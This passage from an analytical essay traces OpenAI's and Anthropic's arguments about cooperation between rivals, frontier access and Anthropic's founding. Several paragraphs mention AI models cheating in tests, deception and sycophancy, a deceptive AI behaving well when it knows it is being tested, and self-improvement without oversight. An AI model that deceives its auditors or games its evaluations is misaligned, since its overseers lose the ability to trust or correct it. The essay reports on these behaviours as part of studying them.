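Many companies had published ethical principles by then, but outsiders could not tell whether they followed them, and some critics spoke of "ethics washing". Brundage and colleagues pointed out that passengers trust an aircraft because laws and institutions exist to keep flying safe, not because of its maker's publicity. They argued that AI developers should therefore make verifiable claims, statements that could prove false and that people can test against evidence. An example is "an outside team spent a month trying to break this system, and here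 is what it found", whereas "we take safety seriously" can't be tested this way.

The report's ten recommendations include audits by outsiders, rewards for people who find safety faults, shared reports of accidents, and records that let investigators reconstruct how a system failed. Brundage and colleagues also wanted at least one laboratory to measure in detail how much computing power a project used. Competitors could use such measurements to check whether a company was doing what it had said. In the game, evidence of this kind gives a company a reason to raise its estimate of p, and it helps a regulator catch companies that rush. They did not think evidence was enough without governments or standards bodies to make safety worthwhile for companies.

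### Collusion, empty promises and rival states

Competition law, to which Brundage and colleagues devoted an appendix, is an obstacle to some of these ideas. It forbids rivals to fix prices, and it can also forbid them to agree to hold back products. Askell and colleagues replied that careful companies would still compete, and that joint research had to comply with the law. This is a good answer for shared tests and safety research. It is less convincing for an agreement to delay a new model, or for OpenAI's promise to assist a rival, which would remove a competitor from the market.

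Another objection is that promises to cooperate are easy to make and bind nobody. Askell and colleagues suggested that companies open up gradually, so that each risks only a little at a time and can stop if the other does not reciprocate. Companies can also make claims that outsiders can verify. The Charter's promise does poorly by this standard, because outsiders cannot test it until a rival is about to build AGI.

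Cooperation could also keep newcomers out. Large companies can afford audits that a start-up can't, and they may help write the standards. Giving careful companies the newest hardware first, as Askell and colleagues suggested, could widen their lead. Clark and Hadfield gave the example of lawyers in England and Wales, whose professional bodies had written rules that limited competition. A 2007 law put the profession's regulators under an independent board, and within three to six years new kinds of provider had about a third of the market. Safety rules therefore don't have to protect established companies, as long as someone other than those companies has the final say over the rules.

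The hardest objection to cooperation is that countries compete with each other, as companies do. Clark and Hadfield expected that governments might delay or abandon regulation to keep pace with other countries. Askell and colleagues wrote about companies and left competition between governments for later research, though others were already working on it. *Artificial General Intelligence*, by Duettmann, Karp and colleagues, summarised a June 2019 meeting in San Francisco that included participants from OpenAI and DeepMind. Brian Tse of Oxford reported there that Chinese and foreign developers had no mechanism for reducing risks together. He recommended partnerships between laboratories, which he thought could continue even when governments were hostile to each other. But the United States was already scrutinising academic exchanges with China, and even well-meant technical exchange might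 help a rival in ways that threatened national security.

This objection has lasted. Amodei gave much the same reason in January 2026 for thinking that a substantial slowdown was untenable.

### Cooperation between OpenAI and Anthropic

By 2025 some of the people who had made these arguments were running Anthropic, a competitor to OpenAI, but the two companies still cooperated on safety. That year, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested four OpenAI models. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was better aligned than its own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable to simulated misuse.

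Here two rivals shared research and opened their systems to criticism, as Askell and colleagues had recommended. Anthropic's praise for o3 is also more believable than praise for its own models would have been. But all the models were already on the market, so neither company had to delay a release.

In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies published an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks by hackers using AI. beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) quotes their call for "collective action" to protect hospitals, water treatment plants and other essential services. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) linked the letter to recent security breaches by AI models, including the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI had said the day before the letter that it could have reacted sooner to prevent. Better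 defences would reduce the harm from AI, but an AI developer can support them without falling behind its rivals.

OpenAI and Anthropic kept competing. Days later, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described both companies as preparing for IPOs that might break records. OpenAI was about to release its Astra model widely, but would at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. Each company had to convince investors that it was growing fast and governments that its models were safe.

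Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered, during tests of models they had not yet released, that some of the cryptographic methods used to secure the internet had weaknesses. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, which Ma (2026) called rare in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, the companies said they had promptly told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods (Anthropic, 2026). They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

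The invented game helps explain why they cooperated here. Both companies depend on the same internet security as everyone else, so they shared the downside, and neither had much to gain by publishing an attack first. They were also under government pressure. The New York Times reported in early December that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research, and VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compared the situation to "a secret regulatory regime". So the statement is good evidence that rivals can handle a dangerous discovery responsibly, but weak evidence that they would hold back a profitable model because they trusted each other to do the same.

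The two companies did not announce a pause, and they now used the objection about rival states to explain why they would continue. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and added that "American labs are not the only research labs".

They had good reasons to keep their methods secret, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking how well they have protected the findings. Both companies did set one deadline, promising to move their own systems to newer cryptography without these weaknesses by the first half of 2027.

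## Why did they say safety researchers had to work at the frontier?

OpenAI's staff wanted rival developers to cooperate, but they also wanted OpenAI to be one of the leaders. Between 2017 and 2020 they repeatedly argued that people who want AI to be safe must work on, or build, the most capable systems. They gave three reasons, usually without separating them: some problems appear only in the most capable systems, the people who build a system decide how safe it is, and others listen to the leaders. Each reason is partly right, but even together they don't justify starting another leading laboratory if doing so makes the others hurry.

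### What they said before 2021

In July 2017 Amodei told Wiblin that OpenAI "as an institution" had the general idea that to work on AI safety, "you have to be at the forefront of AI". He added that people at the forefront were better able to build safety into the final system. He was describing his employer's view, but his career advice suggests that he shared it. He recommended industry labs over universities because the labs had more computing power and were winning the competition for talent. He also said his kind of safety research worked best alongside the most advanced machine learning.

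At the time, a newcomer could learn the latest methods cheaply. Amodei thought a 17-year-old could start with a $1,000 graphics processor, and he had considered buying them for teenagers interested in AI safety. By 2020, when OpenAI trained GPT-3, working at the frontier also required enormous amounts of compute.

OpenAI made this argument in its April 2018 Charter, under the heading "Technical leadership". It wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal with AGI's effects on society, and that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient", but it didn't explain why. It also expected AI to have broad effects before AGI, and said it would try to lead in the areas that suited its mission and expertise. Nobody signed the Charter individually, so it doesn't show which reasons Anthropic's founders found convincing.

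Clark made a similar argument about the United States in his testimony to Congress nine days later. If the country led the development of AI, he wrote, it could "coordinate the global response" to the technology and shape the norms others followed.

He made the argument about research in *Building trustworthy AI systems and combating potential malicious use*, an April 2020 episode of the podcast Gradient Dissent. According to the Weights & Biases transcript, *Building Trustworthy AI Systems*, he said large laboratories were asking academics to listen to a "concern that only really makes sense if you've done experimentation of my scale".

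There is less evidence of what Olah and Daniela Amodei thought. Olah expected networks to become easier to interpret as they approached human ability, and researchers could test this only on stronger networks. That is a reason to want access to such networks, but not necessarily to build them. Daniela Amodei signed the GPT-2 announcement, and discussed work on large models with the Future of Life Institute in 2022, after co-founding Anthropic.

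### Do some dangers appear only in the most capable systems?

The argument about research depends on four premises:

- Some dangerous behaviour appears only in the most capable systems, or researchers can't study it properly in weaker ones.
- Experiments on those systems are a good way to learn how to prevent it.
- Researchers need to start before such systems become common and cheap.
- Only people at the organisations that build the systems can do the experiments.

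Very powerful systems may have problems of their own, as Amodei expected, and experiments on small or older models might never reveal them. Critics can object that such models are good enough, and Amodei's own words and work offer some support. He told Wiblin that the same kind of thing could go wrong with an AGI as with "a very simple agent playing a video game", and his work on human feedback began with cheap experiments on simple games.

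People can study some serious AI failures without a frontier model. The best recent evidence is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, which Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues published in August 2026. AI agents working as researchers at Anthropic reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

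However, researchers already knew how to measure these failures, and they have to discover a new one before they can measure it. The study also suggests a reason for frontier access that hardly applied in 2017. Even if small models are good enough to experiment on, a laboratory with more capable AI agents may do the research faster.

Whether safety researchers need the largest models depends on the failure they want to study. Some abilities appear first in the most capable models, as arithmetic did in GPT-3 and skill at exploiting software flaws did in Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic could start helping organisations defend themselves because it had Mythos Preview before attackers did. But the AI Security Institute found no clear link between cheating and capability.

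Researchers at MIRI objected to the premise about experiments because they thought people needed to understand mathematically how to make a powerful system safe before anyone built one. Amodei distrusted research without experiments, but he did not reject formal methods. He told Wiblin that future systems might combine neural networks with logical reasoning. A network would choose which step of a proof to try, and a formal program would check it, which might allow firm guarantees about the reasoning. He thought mathematicians would make more progress once they knew how their work fitted with existing systems.

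This is a good reason for theorists to learn about machine learning, which Amodei also recommended, but they can do that without joining a frontier lab. The 2022 theorem on reward hacking, for example, did not require a large model.

### Can outsiders do the same research?

Clark recognised in 2020 that academics couldn't check what the largest laboratories told them. He told Weights & Biases that governments should pay for researchers' cloud computing by giving them credits to spend at any of five or six providers. He preferred this to buying machines, which he said lose value faster than cars. He said most researchers would be happy with a server with eight graphics processors, though governments wanted academics to use national supercomputers.

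Such a server would be useful for ordinary research but not for checking the largest experiments. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100 processors, which can each reach at most 0.125 petaflops. Eight of them running at a third of full speed deliver about 0.33 petaflops. Training GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, so the server would need almost 11,000 days, or about 30 years, to repeat it.

Outsiders can still test a model that someone else has trained. The AI Security Institute and Gray Swan found cheating in leading models without building any of their own. But they depend on the companies for access, and testing a finished model reveals less about how a fault developed than watching the training would. Clark's proposal and these tests weaken the claim that safety researchers must work for a frontier developer, but not the claim that some researchers need access to frontier systems.

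Clark also admitted that working at the frontier could distort people's judgement. He said that developers of a new technology see the next several generations as well as the current one, and that with GPT-2, "we did anchor on the future more than the present". He said he would still have released the model in stages, but would have done more research on bias and misuse beforehand.

In the same interview, he predicted that by 2025 AI would generate short videos of specific people, perhaps with sound, and companies did offer such models that year. His experience at OpenAI may have helped him foresee how the technology would develop, but he had not learned from it how dangerous the current model was.

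### Would a delay only postpone the crunch?

Amodei told Wiblin that more time was always good for safety, but that researchers might be unable to solve some of the hardest problems until the last couple of years before AGI. In that case, he said, delay "just delays the crunch period". Wiblin compared this to a student who always writes an essay the night before it is due, so a later deadline makes little difference.

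Suppose AGI would arrive in 2030, and researchers could work on the hardest problems only from 2028. If something delayed AGI by five years, they could work on those problems from 2033 to 2035, which is still two years. This holds only if the delay comes before the two-year period begins, the period stays the same length, and nothing people do in the extra five years helps them once it starts.

A six-month delay during the crunch would give researchers two and a half years to solve the hardest problems instead of two. Amodei reasoned this way in September 2026, arguing that extra time had become valuable because models were finally good enough to learn from.

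Slower AI progress would postpone the crunch and also make it longer. Suppose the hardest problems become visible once systems are within a factor of 100 of the compute that AGI needs. The last hundredfold increase would take about 23 months if compute doubles every 3.4 months, the rate Amodei and Hernandez measured in 2018, and about 45 months if it doubles every 6.8 months.

People can also prepare. If 100 researchers work on safety now and their number grows by 20% a year, there will be about 249 in five years, so a two-year crunch that starts then will have about two and a half times as many people working on it as one that starts now.

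Clark gave another reason to act early. When Weights & Biases asked him for the odds of an AI apocalypse, he said "like 50 percent", but explained that he was thinking of what would happen once a disaster was under way. He thought governments would cope badly, as many were then doing with the pandemic, and that humanity's chances would be extremely poor if people did nothing beforehand. He called a total apocalypse "a little fantastical", partly because robots were still so bad, and thought people had a good chance of preventing one.

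So Amodei's conclusion holds only if the delay comes early and people waste it. He called the question complicated and didn't tell Wiblin that all delay was useless. But his remark is a weak reason to be indifferent to how fast AI develops, because that speed determines how long the crunch lasts.

### Do the people who build a system decide how safe it is?

Amodei's point about building safety into the final system also depends on whoever builds AGI largely determining which precautions it has. Safety-minded employees would have to be able to get those precautions adopted, even when they are expensive or slow the work. And outsiders would have to be unable to achieve as much through laws, public criticism or published research.

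Commercial pressure makes it harder for employees to insist on precautions. OpenAI later wrote that it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for compute. On 12 July Sutskever repeated that spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially every year, though he thought AGI was possible with less than $10 billion of hardware. Nine days later Wiblin published the interview in which Amodei said OpenAI was funded by donations. So OpenAI's leaders already expected staying at the frontier to take far more money than its donors were giving. In the Charter, OpenAI said it would need "substantial resources" and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders. Eleven months after publishing the Charter, it set up a company to take money from outside investors.

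Amodei's own experience shows the limits of influence from inside. Although he was one of OpenAI's most senior researchers, he still had to take his safety demands to Altman, the chief executive. According to thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, he gave Altman a ranked list that included preserving the Charter's promise to help a safer rival.

Tech Brew reports that The New Yorker later argued OpenAI had systematically abandoned its safety-first mission as it grew. The magazine drew on more than 200 pages of Amodei's notes and on memos by Sutskever. Both men had left to start rival companies, so their accounts are not neutral.

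OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit company (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). This is evidence of changed priorities, but it doesn't show that the company's models became less safe. In Gray Swan's December 2026 tests, an OpenAI model cheated least.

Someone who loses such arguments can start a company and make the decisions, as Amodei did. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in training its next model shows that a company's leaders can choose to slow down. But a new company needs investors and customers. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) describes safety principles at OpenAI and Anthropic giving way to an arms race for market share.

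The Charter was probably right that advocacy alone would be insufficient, since somebody has to build the precautions. But the research on bias that Clark cited to Congress in 2018 suggests that outsiders have more influence than the argument implies. In the same testimony, Clark praised the AI Now Institute for working with communities likely to be affected by automated decisions and for producing recommendations that public bodies could use. Governments can do much more, as the United States did when it made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026.

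### Do others listen to the leaders?

Clark's testimony about American leadership was an argument about the influence that comes with being ahead. It works only if governments and other developers pay more attention to whoever has the most capable systems, the leader uses that attention to promote safety, and others then copy its precautions as well as its technology.

Clark told 80,000 Hours in 2019 that he spent perhaps half his time explaining technical trends to policymakers and others. He said officials thought four or five years ahead but "rarely get people giving them a coherent technical description" of what was coming. Someone who worked at a leading laboratory could provide one. In the same interview, Brundage said OpenAI was trying to make it an explicit norm for AI laboratories to consider misuse when deciding what to publish.

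Some companies followed OpenAI's timetable for GPT-2, which was possible only because OpenAI had built the model, but the Brown students published their copy anyway.

People can also get officials' attention without building a large model. Buolamwini's test of Amazon's software gave the House Science Committee clearer evidence of harm than anything Clark offered. Officials may still rely on frontier developers to forecast what the next models will do, because outsiders can't see those models.

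It is harder to tell whether a leading AI company is using its position to improve safety. In 2019 Clark told 80,000 Hours that AI researchers should talk to armed forces so that they could later help make military systems safer. He worried that the United States and China might one day be building autonomous drone swarms in the South China Sea and that neither would take safety advice. In 2026 Axios cited AI companies' deals with the Pentagon as a sign of how far the industry had drifted from its altruistic origins. Such a deal could give a company a chance to improve safety, or it could simply give it a large customer.

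### Does each new leader make the others hurry?

All three reasons also assume that joining the leaders reduces the danger at least as much as it increases it. The history of the leading laboratories is a reason to doubt this. In an account reported by Windows Central, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo says that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind planned to build AGI first and use Google's lead to work on safety, and that Musk, Altman and Sutskever started OpenAI because they feared Hassabis might become a dictator. Some of OpenAI's staff later left to form Anthropic.

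Kokotajlo did not help found any of the three, and his version leaves out other motives, such as scientific ambition. But he identifies a serious weakness in the frontier-access argument. Anyone who trusts themselves more than the current leaders can use it, so it can justify one new competitor after another. Askell and her colleagues warned in 2019 that competition could push developers to cut corners. A founder who accepts both arguments has to explain why their own company will reduce that pressure rather than add to it.

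OpenAI's defenders could say that others, such as Google, would have built large models anyway. A new company also adds less pressure when several rivals are already racing than when there is only one.

The size of the effect matters most during the crunch that Amodei described. Suppose a new competitor makes the whole field move 25% faster, so that the 23 months in the earlier example become about 18. To make up for the lost time, the newcomer would have to increase the whole field's monthly safety work by 25%. Anthropic may have done better or worse than this, but nobody knows how fast its rivals would have moved without it.

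## How did these arguments become Anthropic's stated reason to exist?

When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020, they took most of their research programme with them. Over the next few years, they also came to justify the company's existence with two of their more debatable claims: that AI would keep improving with more compute, and that safety researchers needed the most capable models. They did not carry over OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safer rival. They said little publicly at the time about why they were leaving, and most of the detailed explanations came years later, when the two companies were competing for customers.

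### A friendly announcement

OpenAI announced on 29 December 2020 that Dario Amodei was leaving. OpenAI (2020) wrote that he and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" had told the company their new project would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". Altman wished them well and looked forward to working with them. Earlier that month, Amodei had told staff that both sides wanted safe AGI and that everyone in the field had to work together.

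In the same notice, OpenAI put Mira Murati in charge of research, products and partnerships. She said that using the models in products would give OpenAI experience of releasing AI safely. The people leaving, by contrast, wanted to concentrate on research. The notice mentions no quarrel, but companies seldom announce one when a senior executive leaves.

At least nine other OpenAI employees joined Dario and Daniela Amodei at Anthropic, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*.

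### Why did they leave?

Some of OpenAI's staff were unhappy well before the departures. In February 2020 Karen Hao published a profile of OpenAI in MIT Technology Review, based on three days at its office and nearly three dozen interviews. She wrote that fierce competitiveness and "mounting pressure for ever more funding" had eroded its ideals of transparency, openness and collaboration (the passage is reproduced in the forum post *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general)*). Hindsight about Anthropic can't have influenced her report, but the passage doesn't show that the people who later left agreed with it.

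The next explanation for the split was OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft. In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. In September 2020 it obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3. When Anthropic announced its first funding in May 2021, *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism* (Waters and Kruppa, 2021) reported in the Financial Times that the split followed differences over OpenAI's direction after the investment. Matuschak's *Anthropic AI* quotes the sentence, which cites two unnamed people familiar with the split. Contrary Research adds that many at OpenAI, including Clark and Olah, feared "industrial capture", or control of AI by one company.

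In November 2024 Amodei rejected this explanation, telling the podcaster Lex Fridman that the group had not left out of dislike for the Microsoft deal or for selling products, although it had argued a good deal about how to do both. Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) partly reconciles the two versions. She reports that Amodei and others who worked on safety were alarmed to learn how much Altman had promised Microsoft, because those promises might make it hard to hold back an unsafe model.

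The founders' public explanation was mild at first. In 2022 Dario Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that the group had been making a "focused bet" on scaling plus safety inside a larger organisation, and wanted one that made every strategic decision with that bet in mind. He was blunter in later years. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, he said the group had come to believe that scaling would work and that such a powerful technology had to be handled properly, and had doubted that OpenAI was serious about handling it properly. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer*, he has also said that he left because he lost trust in the leadership's sincerity, not because of technical disagreements. In a Bloomberg interview quoted in Business Today's *Why argue with someone when you don't have* (2026), he said he saw no point in arguing with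 people whose vision he didn't share and whom he didn't trust.

A March 2026 Wall Street Journal report, republished by To Vima, describes what the distrust was about. In 2018, Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. Altman promised, but Amodei then learned that Altman had told both men they could fire him if he did badly. Amodei had once considered quitting before this, after Brockman suggested selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, which include Russia and China.

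Some of the quarrels were about status. Dario Amodei was angry that Brockman and Altman had arranged to meet Barack Obama without telling him. In early 2020 Altman accused both Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board, which they denied. That autumn, when Altman asked Dario to stay, Dario said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman. The Journal concluded that the founders left over power and credit as well as safety.

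These reasons are hard to separate. A dispute about trust can also be about safety, because someone who doesn't trust a chief executive's promises can't rely on the ones about safety. The meeting with Obama is harder to connect to safety. The founders are unlikely to have objected to Microsoft's investment just because it was outside money, since Anthropic itself had raised $141 billion by October 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), 141 times Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI.

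The founders also made their charge of untrustworthiness when they stood to gain from it. The Journal reports that Anthropic's staff privately describe its brand as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals. That doesn't make the charge false, and the Journal interviewed people at both companies. But of the explanations cited here, only those from OpenAI's notice and Waters and Kruppa's unnamed sources date from within six months of the departures, and both concern the company's direction.

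Amodei wrote down his reasons at the time in a memo, which the Journal described more than five years later. He distinguished "market companies" such as OpenAI, which hoped to improve the world by selling products, from "public-good companies", which would do safety research and address the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the best mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

### The launch

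Anthropic's first public statement was much blander than that memo. Anthropic (2021) announced on 28 May that it had raised $124 million to make large AI systems more reliable and easier to interpret, and to build human feedback into their development and use. All three aims continued the founders' earlier work. The announcement listed "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", "AI and Compute", the scaling laws, GPT-3 and the research on human preferences as the team's previous work, although many of the people who had done it, including Christiano and Schulman, had not joined Anthropic.

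The announcement doesn't mention AGI, catastrophe or a race between developers. It does say that Anthropic would build "more capable, general, and reliable" systems and then deploy them, so Anthropic planned to sell something from the start. The lead investor, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, had funded research on existential risk for years and would already have known about these concerns.

Amodei was nearly as reserved in the 2022 interview. He called the idea that powerful AI might threaten humanity "an argument with many steps" that seemed at least potentially legitimate, but he wasn't sure there was much value in talking about it a lot yet. He had been more direct with Wiblin five years earlier. He also compared large models to a company's computers or offices, saying they were neutral and what mattered was the work people did on top of them. The comparison makes the models sound too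 harmless, because a model, unlike an office, can write propaganda for anyone who gains control of it.

The interview connected scaling to safety more clearly than the papers of 2020 had. Kaplan and colleagues had treated sudden jumps in ability as a question about performance. Amodei now called them a small-scale version of the very fast change that people feared as AI approached human ability, and gave arithmetic as an example. He wanted to study such jumps while they were harmless so that researchers would recognise something similar later, though he admitted that they might still fail to recognise it.

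He also explained why Anthropic was pursuing several of the founders' old research programmes at once. If one method catches 90% of a model's bad behaviour, 10% gets through. A second method that also catches 90% reduces this to 1% if the two methods' mistakes are unrelated, but adds nothing if both miss the same things. If the second method misses half of what the first missed, 5% gets through. So interpretability complements human feedback well if it can find faults that fool the people giving the feedback, as the robot hand did in 2017.

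Anthropic had registered as a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a social purpose written into its legal form. Daniela Amodei said that if it held back a profitable model for safety reasons, shareholders could not successfully sue it for failing to maximise their returns. This protects managers who choose safety but doesn't require them to do so. Dario Amodei thought the form was useful mostly for telling investors and employees what to expect.

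### "A major reason Anthropic exists"

On 8 March 2023 Anthropic set out the whole argument in its own name in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It reasoned that developers were using exponentially more compute, that more compute reliably made AI better, and that AI might therefore equal or exceed people at most intellectual tasks within a decade. It said that nobody knew how to make such systems behave well. Anthropic thought researchers could find out only by working on the most capable models, and it called this belief "a major reason Anthropic exists as an organization". That December, Kaplan's *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (2023) gave US senators much the same account of why the company was founded.

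Anthropic was more confident about scaling than its founders had been at OpenAI. In 2018 Amodei and Hernandez had asked people to prepare in case progress was fast, and the GPT-3 paper had said that training models only to predict text would probably reach a limit. In 2023 Anthropic called rapid progress a predictable consequence of the growth in compute. One new reason it gave was that AI had overcome several possible obstacles since 2019, such as logical reasoning and handling images as well as text. The other was that training a leading model still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, so developers could afford to scale up much further. Anthropic conceded that its whole view might be "completely wrongheaded" and that working on AI might have biased its judgement.

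Anthropic also added to the case for working at the frontier. It wrote that some safety methods don't work on small models, including debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei had proposed in 2018, and Anthropic's own technique, Constitutional AI. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and corrects its answers according to written principles. Anthropic also wrote that large models might be the only way to produce convincing evidence that large models were dangerous. OpenAI's Charter had not used this argument. The argument gives a frontier company a purpose even if safety research fails, because the company could then show everyone else why they should stop.

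The table compares the founders' positions before 2021 with Anthropic's later ones.

| Position before 2021 | Anthropic's version | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Study accidents through experiments on existing systems (2016) | Experiments are the main source of evidence about safety (2023) | Carried over |
| Train systems on people's judgements (2017) | Use human feedback, and AI systems to help supervise other AI (2023) | Carried over and extended |
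| Inspect networks before releasing them (2019) | Inspect them for deception in particular (2023) | Carried over, with a harder aim |
| Hold back risky work (2018–2019) | Keep most research on capabilities private (2023) | Carried over |
| More compute improves AI, so prepare (2018) | AI may match people at most intellectual tasks within a decade (2023) | Hardened |
| Safety work needs people at the frontier (2017–2018) | This is a major reason for the company to exist (2023) | Hardened |
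| Stop competing with a safer project that is close to AGI (2018) | No such promise in the 2021 or 2023 statements | Dropped |

The third row describes an ambitious goal. Hubinger had warned in 2019 that Olah's audits would help only as long as the AI wasn't trying to deceive the auditors. In 2023 Anthropic hoped interpretability would catch a deceptive AI that behaves well in tests because it knows they are tests. It called this "a big, risky bet".

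### Is powerful AI coming regardless?

Anthropic's stated reason for building a technology it fears is that others will build it anyway. In Claude's constitution, which it published in January 2026 to describe how its models should think and behave, Anthropic wrote that it was making "a calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others.

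The founders already held most of this view at OpenAI. In 2017 Amodei told Wiblin that AGI would definitely come and that its timing depended on the whole field. The scaling papers then implied that anyone with enough money could make progress. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it might have preferred the change to take centuries, but that people had to prepare for "the outcomes we anticipate and not the ones we hope for".

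But "coming regardless" can mean either that somebody will build powerful AI eventually or that it will arrive at about the same time whatever Anthropic does. Anthropic's argument depends on something close to the second meaning, because a new competitor that brings the danger forward by several years has done harm even if the danger was always coming. Scaling laws can't settle the question, because they predict how good a model will be if somebody pays for the compute, not whether anybody will pay for it.

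In 2022, Amodei remarked that everyone seemed to have a large language model, mentioning DeepMind, Google, China, South Korea and Israel. This suggests that large models would have spread without Anthropic. It may also suggest that the others learned what was worth building from GPT-3, which he and his co-founders had helped to build.

By autumn 2026 Amodei no longer treated the speed of AI development as fixed. He was asking companies to slow down, which makes sense only if their choices affect the pace. On this view, AI is coming regardless, but Anthropic is partly responsible for how fast it arrives.

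### What happened to the promise to stop competing?

According to the Journal, Amodei contributed more to the Charter than Brockman did and later pressed Altman to preserve the Charter's promise. Yet Anthropic included no similar promise in its launch announcement or its 2023 statement, and did not explain the omission in either.

Anthropic offered other restraints. In 2022 Amodei said the company should not race ahead, encourage hype or build models much bigger than other organisations', and that it only needed models "reasonably close to state of the art". Anthropic kept to this at first. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and released it only when the public state of the art had nearly caught up. In 2023 it also planned to commit to developing models above certain levels of ability only if it could meet safety standards. If safety turned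 out to be essentially unsolvable, it would "sound the alarm" and try to get the world to stop.

This last condition works differently from the Charter's. Suppose two careful companies are each a year from AGI and think their safety methods work. Under the Charter, one should stop competing and help the other, but under Anthropic's 2023 statement both can carry on, and each has a reason to hurry. Anthropic would call for a halt only on evidence that safety was failing, and it warned that such evidence might appear suddenly and be hard to spot. It wrote that it should therefore assume the worst until it had "sufficient evidence" otherwise, but didn't say how much would be sufficient.

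The restraint of 2022 did not last, and by 2026 Anthropic was building models that advanced the frontier.

Critics charge that by founding another frontier company, Anthropic's founders added to the race they had warned about. Matuschak objected that Anthropic never discussed incentives in its 2023 statement, although founders, investors and employees would all have strong reasons to speed AI up, and that it ignored how its actions would affect other laboratories. In the same statement, Anthropic accepted that safety research might speed up dangerous technology and said it must make every effort to avoid this. But it argued that vital safety research would slow dramatically if the most careful researchers worked only with models far behind the frontier. It also said it had mostly kept its capabilities research unpublished and had held back the first Claude. These arguments explain why Anthropic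 took the risk but not how large the risk was, and Matuschak's point about investors became more serious with every funding round.

### What Anthropic told its shareholders

In October 2026, Anthropic filed the prospectus for its share sale. It warned investors that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Anthropic had given no such warning when it announced its first funding in 2021. However, a company has a legal reason to list every risk it can think of in a prospectus, since investors may sue over one it left out. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly. He thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal company.

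When it came to slowing AI development, Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did, but by Mowshowitz's reading it would accept other limits only if the whole industry did. Askell and her colleagues had described this collective action problem in 2019. The founders had presented Anthropic as a company that could put its mission first, but on this reading it was asking for the same protection from competition as any other company.

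The biggest change concerns AI that improves itself. In 2022 Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that a system might someday build better versions of itself, but that nobody could do it yet. In 2023 Anthropic mentioned that this might make progress dangerously fast. Mowshowitz reports that the prospectus makes "closing the loop" in this way the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. When Kaplan warned in December against self-improvement without human oversight, Anthropic had already told investors that it needed AI that could improve itself.

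Anthropic had also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing, about 6,500 times what it raised in its first funding round. It can pay for that only with very large sales, which will test the legal structure that Daniela Amodei described in 2022.

The prospectus also shows who would have the final say if safety and sales conflicted. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders meant to keep the company to its mission. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, which will take control only after enough founders have left. The founders say they left OpenAI because they could not trust the people in charge, and anyone who relies on Anthropic's promises now has to trust the founders.
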